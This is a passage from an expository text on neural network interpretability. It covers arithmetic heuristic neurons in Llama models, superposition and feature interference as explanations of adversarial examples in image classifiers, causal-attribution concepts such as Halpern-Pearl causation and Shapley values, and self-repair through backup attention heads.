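| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 98 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
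| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, although no single rule is enough to identify it. There are many more than three real neurons, and they contribute unequal amounts.

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched in activations from other arithmetic prompts and kept the heads and MLPs that mattered most. They then replaced every other component's activations with their average over arithmetic prompts. The circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance it preserved, averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This score is based on the correct answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit. A circuit can therefore score well even when another number has a slightly higher logit, so 0.96 does not mean the circuit alone answers 96% of prompts correctly.

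Within the later MLPs, faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 neurons for each operation over 16 layers. To label a neuron, they compared the sums that fit a candidate rule with an equal number of sums on which the neuron was most active or gave the answer most support. If the two lists overlapped by more than 60%, they counted the neuron as following the rule. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. The standard allows many exceptions, and the researchers devised the candidate rules after looking at the neurons.

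Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels by switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums that fit the rule, and by less on sums that did not. They say accuracy didn't collapse because some neurons fail to respond to sums that fit their rule, and because the neurons for other rules still support the answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that fit a particular sum lowered accuracy more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

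### Wrong answers with enough rules

Llama3-8B got 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. Too few rules might apply to the sums the model gets wrong, or enough rules might apply but provide too little support. They compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

On average, the sums the model got wrong had more associated neurons than the sums it got right, which is evidence that a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. But together those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. A neuron may respond weakly to a sum that fits its rule, or its output may raise the correct number's logit less than those of other numbers in the same range.

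This evidence is fairly weak. The samples are small, the average difference is slight, and the comparison covers only support for the correct answer. The neurons may also have increased support for the wrong answer the model gave. All the sums used whole numbers with one-token answers, so the results aren't direct evidence about errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.8.

The same sort of mechanism appeared in Llama3-70B and in two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B got only 4% of subtractions right, so a model can have many such rules and still calculate badly. Its rules accumulated gradually during training. At the checkpoints that Nikankin and colleagues examined, neurons that kept their rule until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of all the rules' contribution to accuracy.

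### The same sums in symbols, words and code

A model may get a calculation right in one format and wrong in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The 8-billion-parameter model got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

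They ranked the neurons separately for each format and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the rankings, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that other neurons are specific to one format. Switching off the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone could nearly replace the later MLPs, provided that the attention heads and earlier layers remained intact.

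Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right when they were written in code or words but wrong when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of failures, while those from code gave less consistent results. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

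They conclude that most failures in one format come from the wrong activation levels in a shared circuit, and that the model does not use a separate circuit for each format. However, the copied activations may already encode the answer by these layers, so the repair shows that the shared neurons can deliver it in any format but doesn't locate the original fault, which may lie in earlier layers that gave those neurons poor information.

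The neurons' roles are also less stable than their membership in the circuit. In the 8-billion-parameter model, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, and this share ranged from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. Partial agreement was more common, with an average overlap of 0.75 between a neuron's families in any two formats, where 1 would mean identical labels.

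Researchers also disagree about how to describe such calculations. Naganna and colleagues cite rival accounts in which models work digit by digit or represent numbers geometrically, while researchers at Anthropic found that Claude adds through separate pathways for rough size and exact digits. Claude's own explanation of how it did the sum omits these pathways. Some of these accounts may be compatible. For instance, a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could draw on a representation of numbers that repeats every ten. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features like this as one part of the larger collection of rules.

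## Interference between features that share directions

The heads and neurons behind "Italy" and 158 mostly supply relevant evidence. An output can also include contributions that are unrelated to the question and arise only from *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give two examples of how common superposition is in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in a 512-dimensional space, so some of the 1,000 class directions have to overlap.

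### Reading one feature among many

Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later component reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. Since vⱼ·vⱼ = 1, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is *interference* from other features. Each one adds its strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and this feature's direction, so inactive features, which have a strength of zero, add nothing.

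In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√512, or about 0.044, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. If n unrelated features are active at strength 1 and the signs are random, the overlaps partly cancel and the interference is typically 0.044√n. If all the overlaps have the same sign, they add up to about 0.035n, because the average absolute overlap is about 0.035.

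| Unrelated features active | Typical interference with random signs | Interference with aligned signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 29 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 3.5 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 18 |

When 100 unrelated features contribute with random signs, a component that reads an absent feature receives a total of about 0.44, which a threshold could filter out. If the signs align, the total rises to 3.5, more than three times the 1.0 that the feature itself would supply at full strength. Each unrelated feature adds only 0.035 on average, so removing any one would make almost no difference.

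Interference usually stays small because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. A photograph of a kitchen activates few of the features for birds, ships or handwriting. Training may also reduce interference. Stevinson and colleagues propose that features which often occur together end up in directions that interfere little with each other. The larger overlaps would then be between features that rarely occur together. An input with an unusual combination of features could therefore cause more interference than usual.

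### Why training accepts the overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. The compressed vector is h = Wx, and the reconstruction is ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a set of learned constants. Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

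The simplest case has two features, A and B, and one dimension. The network can give A the direction +1 and B the direction −1. When only A is active, at strength 1, the hidden value is 1. The network then reads A as 1 and B as −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both values are correct. When both features are fully active, they cancel to 0 and the network loses both. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. The network can therefore store two features in one dimension, and they rarely interfere. Without ReLU, the −1 would remain as an error every time A was active, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

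Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. The number it stored depended on how often the features were zero. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon. Some directions in the pentagon overlap positively, which causes small positive interference. A negative value in the bias b can push this interference below zero, where ReLU removes it.

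The pentagon also shows how an adversary can exploit the overlap. Each direction has an overlap of about 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two. Suppose the adversary can change the input by a total distance of ε and wants to raise the reading of one feature. Without superposition, the best option is to change that feature alone, which raises its reading by ε. In the pentagon, the adversary can spread the change over all five features in proportion to their overlaps with the target feature. Ignoring ReLU and the constants, this raises the reading by ε√(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 1.58ε. The square of 1.58 is about 2.5, the number of features per dimension.

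Elhage and colleagues found a similar relationship in their trained networks when they let an adversary change the input by 10% of its average size. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times the level of a network without it and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove the weakness, because superposition is the best strategy for sparse features even with unlimited data. They were reluctant to guess how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

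### Tests in small networks and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, with features that were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and more superposition generally went with greater vulnerability. But vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

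Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same level of sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained networks. In one pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about half as large in the network trained on the mixture.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they had no way to change its amount of superposition. Instead, they compared versions that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton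 and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But a robust network may also have stopped using features that an adversary can easily change, whether or not their directions overlapped much, which would leave less for the autoencoder to rebuild.

They also counted active features in ordinary and adversarial images. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, raised the average count from 126 to 351. This is consistent with interference, because an attack that exploits it should activate many extra features. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128, but it is also a weaker attack.

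Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after every attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. The attack that most efficiently raises class k's margin over class j is proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wₖ is the direction the network uses to score class k. This attack changes the evidence for every class, including unrelated ones, according to how much that class's direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ.

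The attacks that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is not very surprising, since the network is linear and the attack follows its gradient. Removing the compression was more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own direction. None of 1,000 attempted attacks then succeeded at any size tested, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

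An attack on one network was more likely to fool another when correlations linked the features in the training data. When the features were independent, networks with different random starting values arranged their feature directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With features correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features in a ring, 98% transferred because the networks had learned nearly the same arrangement.

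The evidence is more mixed in vision transformers, which process images. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that changed a network's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with an average correlation of 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but 0.16 when it had 10.

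Attacks still succeeded in the networks with 10 dimensions, unlike in the artificial task. They may have worked through interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or through something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Overlap also affects the connections between features. Suppose a network needs "dog" to influence "bark", and both pass through a layer where "dog" overlaps slightly with "violin". "Violin" will then influence "bark" too, although nothing in the training data supports that connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights*. They trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions to reproduce their inputs, each from a different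 random start. The connections that the task required were positive in both. The remaining connections in one network were unrelated to those in the other, as one would expect if they were by-products of overlap. Olah and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a clear case of interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

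The same model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", although none of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads score "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because it is the only token that all three score fairly highly. The sum resembles the one that produced "Italy", except that some of its terms may be little more than noise.

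Turner and colleagues rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. They measured how much each connection changed the output and, for a sample of them, whether it improved or worsened the predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's average loss by only about 0.01 nats. The most influential connections were nearly all helpful, and in every group the strongest helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of the strongest harmful one.

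The size of a connection is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is large, but it seldom matters because other paths lower the score of "utions" so much. These measurements come from ordinary text. An adversarial or unusual input might remove the opposing contributions and let such a connection affect the output, but Turner and colleagues did not test this.

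### Weak features that carry real information

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that many of the weak signals adversaries exploit are real patterns in the data, which help to classify ordinary images even though people can't see them.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is *non-robust*, like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

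To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph, say of a dog, imperceptibly until a standard classifier labelled it as another class, say "cat". They then labelled the altered photograph "cat" and trained a new classifier only on such images. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats. When they chose the new class at random, the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

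They also ran a stricter version in which every class had a fixed replacement label. All the altered dogs might be labeled "cat", for example, so a classifier that learned from the visible dog shapes would mislabel real dogs. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary images, so much of its ability to recognize cats must have come from the alterations.

The same idea can explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Designs that learned more from those images were more susceptible to attacks made for the original classifier.

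Another of their experiments suggests that the training data contribute to the weakness. They altered the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that the protection was limited. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 3 of its 255 brightness steps, the classifier was right 42% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the original images. At 8 steps it was right 2% of the time, compared with 62% for a network trained directly on adversarial images.

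### Where the two explanations differ

| | Fragile but real features | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| What an attack adds to an image | Patterns that accompany the target class in ordinary images | Mostly patterns for unrelated features whose directions overlap with the target's |
| When an attack transfers | When both networks have learned the same fragile patterns | When both networks have arranged their features similarly |
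| What would reduce vulnerability | Removing the patterns from the data, or training networks not to use them | Giving features more dimensions, storing fewer of them or arranging them differently |

The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence for the first explanation. If an attack consisted only of unrelated patterns, a classifier trained on the altered images would associate those patterns with "cat", which would not help it recognise photographs of real cats.

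However, an attack that exploits interference also contains some real evidence for the target. In the pentagon, the adversary changes the target feature as well as the four that overlap with it. With 5,000 features in random directions in 512 dimensions, the target feature would account for about 9% of the squared size of the most efficient attack. A new classifier might learn from this evidence. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that attacks combine circuits that are each useful on their own, but they don't test whether this could produce the accuracy Ilyas and colleagues measured.

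Both explanations could therefore be true of a single attack. A pattern might be predictive in the data and also have a direction that overlaps with many others, which would make it easier to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction relates to the boundary between classes. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with robust features that people would recognise.

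Crawford and colleagues found evidence that some attacks use no real features. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then designed attacks to fool one network without affecting others that differed only in their random starting values. Training on those images gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Applying the small crops, rotations, flips and colour changes that the network had seen in training returned 86% of these images to their original class, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the false one.

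Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how common such examples are. They counted an attack as mostly independent of real features if it changed the average output of four similar networks by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes. Among successful attacks, 40% of those of up to 3 brightness steps met this standard, compared with only 0.2% at 8 steps. Larger attacks on these networks therefore nearly always changed features that the other networks also used.

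Crawford and colleagues connect the attacks that don't transfer with sharp dips in the network's loss, where a small further change to the image restores the right answer. A training method that discourages sharpness reduced the share of such attacks at 3 steps from 40% to 16%, without making the real features any harder to manipulate. Interference might also explain these attacks, since Stevinson and colleagues found very little transfer between networks that had arranged their features differently, but Crawford and colleagues did not measure superposition.

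Whether attacks transfer between networks doesn't distinguish the explanations either. The 98% transfer rate in the artificial task shows that interference can produce attacks that transfer almost perfectly when the data lead networks to arrange features in the same way. A more decisive experiment would vary the amount of superposition throughout an image classifier while keeping its training data and accuracy the same, then repeat the relabelling test on the resulting attacks. Gorton and Lewis had no method to vary superposition this way in a real network, and the narrow layer that Stevinson and colleagues inserted changes only the last step before the class scores.

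## When a signal that changes nothing alone is still a cause

Removing one of the two hundred small components in the invented network leaves the output unchanged, as does removing one of the many unrelated features that can together make an absent feature seem present. Each is still a cause of the result, just as a vote for the winning candidate helps elect her even if she would have won without it.

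### The no-difference argument

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A cause of an event is something without which the event would not have happened.
2. Without any one of the weak signals, the network would still have produced A.
3. So no weak signal is a cause of output A.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

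The second premise is true if the event is that A outscores B, but false if the event is described more precisely, because removing any one signal would have reduced the margin from 0.51 to 0.49 and made A slightly less likely under sampling. Similarly, if Mr B beats Mr G by 11–0, no single vote changes the winner, though each changes the count. If he wins 6–5, each of his six votes also changes the winner.

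The first premise is the *but-for test*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it from David Hume to the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis and argues that most causal experiments on neural networks take it for granted. Lewis himself did not fully accept the premise. He held that if an effect depends on an event, that is enough to make the event a cause, but that causation does not require such dependence. He later extended his account to include influence on how or when an event happens.

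The election shows why one might doubt the premise, which implies that six people each caused Mr B's victory when he barely won, and that nobody did when he won unanimously. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a case from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, which seems plainly wrong.

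Here one cause acts and keeps a second from acting, which philosophers call *preemption*. If the two rocks had hit together, it would have been *overdetermination*, in which several causes act at once and each is enough alone. The two hundred signals are a different case, because it takes 175 of them to outweigh the opposing component.

### Causes in sets

One reply is to apply the but-for test to groups of signals. Without the two hundred signals, A would have lost, so the whole group is a cause. But the group is larger than necessary, since removing any 26 of its signals is enough to make B win.

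In 2015, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition that takes this into account, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts it for neural networks. Under this definition, a set of events is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome but changing only some of them would not have. When testing this, one may hold other variables at their actual values. In the example, each of the about 3 × 10³² sets of 26 small signals is a cause. Each is a *distributed cause*, a set of signals that together bring about an output although no single member is needed.

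Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a signal is a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's own approach. Any 175 signals are sufficient for A because they add up to 3.50, against the opposing 3.49. Each signal in such a set is necessary to it because the other 174 add up to only 3.48. Every signal belongs to at least one such set, so each is a cause under the test.

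An earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl also counts single signals as causes. Under it, a signal can count as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after a change in other things, which they call a contingency. If 25 other signals are missing, the margin is 0.01, and removing this one too makes B win. The signal is therefore a cause, even though the outcome did not depend on it in the unchanged network.

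Without further conditions, this would make almost anything a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, yet his rock never touched it. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome still occurs in the contingency even if we reset any of the intermediate events to what actually happened. Billy's throw fails this test because, in the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole once we restore the fact that his rock did not hit it. The test works only if the model includes whether each rock hits. Chockler and Halpern show that under a simpler model, which includes only who threw, both throws are causes.

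### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern use this definition to give each candidate cause a *degree of responsibility*. The degree is zero if the candidate is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things one has to change before the outcome depends on the candidate. In the 6–5 election, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to change sides first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. With 1,001 votes to none, the degree falls to 1/501.

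For a small signal in the example, k is 25, so the degree is 1/26, or about 0.038. The opposing component's degree is zero, because no set of removals makes A's win depend on its presence.

The degree of responsibility reflects how many failures the output can withstand, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance in engineered systems. The degrees of the two hundred signals add up to 7.7, so they are not shares of the output. They also barely reflect how much each signal contributes. If one component supplied 0.04 in place of two that supplied 0.02 each, its degree would be 1/25. The result also depends on how one divides the network. If the two hundred signals were divided into twenty groups of ten, each group would add 0.20 and have a degree of 1/3, since the output would depend on it after only two others were removed.

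### Shares of the margin and shares of the win

*Shapley values*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divide a total into shares. The calculation starts with every component off, turns them on one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in a chosen quantity. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols, if v(S) is the quantity when only the components in S are on, component i's value is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders, where S is the set of components turned on before i. The values add up to the difference in the quantity between all components on and all components off.

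If the quantity is the margin, the order makes no difference. Each small signal always adds 0.02 and the opposing component always subtracts 3.49, so the values equal the direct contributions and add up to 0.51.

Now let the quantity be 1 when A has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so the tie with everything off counts as 0. The opposing component is equally likely to come on after any number of small signals from 0 to 200. If between 1 and 174 of them are already on, it moves A from ahead to behind, a change of −1. The quantity doesn't change if none are on, because A was not ahead, or if 175 or more are on, because A stays ahead. The opposing component's Shapley value is therefore −174/201, or about −0.87. All the values must add up to 1, so the small signals' values total about 1.87, or about 0.0093 each.

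| Measure | One small signal | Opposing component | Sum over all 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it changes the winner | No | No | |
| Degree of responsibility for A's win | 0.038 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Shapley value for the margin | 0.02 | −3.49 | 0.51 |
| Shapley value for the win | 0.0093 | −0.87 | 1 |

The shares of the win are sensitive to details that barely affect the shares of the margin. If the initial tie counted as a win for A, each small signal would get 0.0044. If the opposing component were always on as part of the background, each would get exactly 1/200, or 0.005. Saying that a signal "accounts for" some percentage of an output therefore means little unless we specify the quantity, the baseline and the components that share the credit. Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most networks, because the number of sets of components doubles with each one added.

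### Backup heads and negative heads

The components of the invented network don't affect one another, but in trained networks, removing one component can change what others do. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small while studying the Mary and John sentences. They call the task *indirect object identification* because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave".

Three steps solve the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The model does something similar. Two kinds of head detect the repetition of "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend directly from the second "John" to the first. *Induction heads* provide much the same information in a different way, using the output of *previous token heads*, which mark the word after the first "John" as following that name. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 then send the name movers mainly the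 position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

To check for duplicates, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured "John". According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one backup head in layer 10 directly contributes 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 without the name movers.

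The margin also recovers in part because the two heads that lower the correct name's score have a weaker effect when the name movers are gone. These heads, which Wang and colleagues call *negative name movers*, lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, in which the name movers are like Suzy's rock and the backup heads are like Billy's. Mueller adds that ordinary ablation would reveal the first cause and miss the backup. But ablation can reveal the first cause only if the backup is incomplete, because with a perfect backup, removing either one alone would change nothing.

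Wang and colleagues had found the name movers with *path patching*, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes. They changed what each head sent towards the logits while holding the other heads' outputs at their original values. Halpern's 2015 definition similarly allows us to hold the backup heads at their actual, low level, and the output then depends on the name movers.

Chockler and Halpern point out that such a contingency may be unreasonable. In Suzy's case, it requires Billy, whose aim is perfect, to throw and miss. Suzy's responsibility is 1 if this is allowed and 1/2 if it is not. Freezing the backup heads may also be unreasonable, because they would not stay at their usual level if the name movers were missing.

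Two of the tests that Wang and colleagues applied to their 26-head circuit also rely on contingencies. To test *minimality*, they took each head in turn and looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make it matter. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original margin. To test *completeness*, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the margins remained similar. They did when the heads were chosen at random or by type, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original. The circuit therefore omits something the model can use when certain heads are missing.

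### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this behaviour, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

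McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. After they replaced an attention layer that had favoured the correct answer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would then lower it by only about 0.3.

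A later layer that contributes more is doing work that another part would have done, whereas an MLP that subtracts less may simply have less to oppose. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the first one's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this *anti-erasure*.

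Suppose the opposing component reacted to the two hundred small signals, always subtracting 87.25% of whatever they added. With all of them on, it would still subtract 3.49 and the margin would still be 0.51, so an ordinary run would not distinguish this network from one with a fixed opposing component. But each removal would now lower the margin by only 0.00255, and overturning the output would take all 200 removals instead of 26. Freezing the opposing component at −3.49 would bring the number back to 26.

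Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, mostly with a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a head with a direct contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that had supported the correct answer improved the model's prediction.

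Part of this repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits, because removing a head tends to shrink the final vector and therefore the divisor. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the rescaling adds about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda give only a rough estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with the logit measured relative to the vocabulary average. Rescaling also enlarges rival tokens' logits, so it restores less of the margin between two close competitors.

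In the final MLP, a few anti-erasing neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active of these anti-erasing neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

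Models never lose heads in normal use, so it is unclear why they can compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda discuss the *iterative inference hypothesis*, which holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the answer and many components each reduce whatever error remains in it. If one head has not supplied the name, a later head that can do so will. In support, they report that the backup heads start moving names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. However, some basic heads, including induction heads, seem to have no backup, so the hypothesis may cover only some tasks.

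Recent work suggests that much of what looks like a response to damage is already present in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that components which oppose one another are always linked, and that deletion only exposes the link. On the Mary and John task, all seven heads that followed its proposed relation between intervention and response were opponents of this sort. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M one by one increased the backup contribution and reduced the standing suppression almost to zero. But cutting only the direct connections from those heads to selected backup heads did not make the backups contribute more, so they must respond to something less direct than the missing input.

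Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition between neighbouring layers on nearly every token of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the missing contribution. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads. It also concerns whole vectors, which can oppose each other without affecting the margin between a given pair of tokens.

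### What single ablations miss

Self-repair makes a component's importance ambiguous. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct contribution and a perfect replacement is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causation may help answer this. Such a head would probably be a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, because it supplied the answer on the run being explained. An engineer who wants to know whether the head is safe to delete would care more about the ablation result.

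Finding that a component has no effect is weak evidence that it has no role, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues. Mueller describes how two neurons could mask each other's effects. Suppose both feed a third neuron whose activation levels off at 1. In an invented example with a logistic curve, the third neuron's activation is 0.05 with neither input, 0.95 with one and almost 1 with both. Removing either input lowers the activation by only about 5%, so a search that tests one neuron at a time might discard both, even though removing both would lower it to 0.05.

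To find such causes, Mueller recommends removing components in combination, and testing each component both by removing its activity where it is present and by adding it where it is normally absent. Testing every combination is impossible, so researchers would have to build up sets step by step. More varied inputs can also help, because two neurons that do the same thing on one narrow set of prompts may differ on another.

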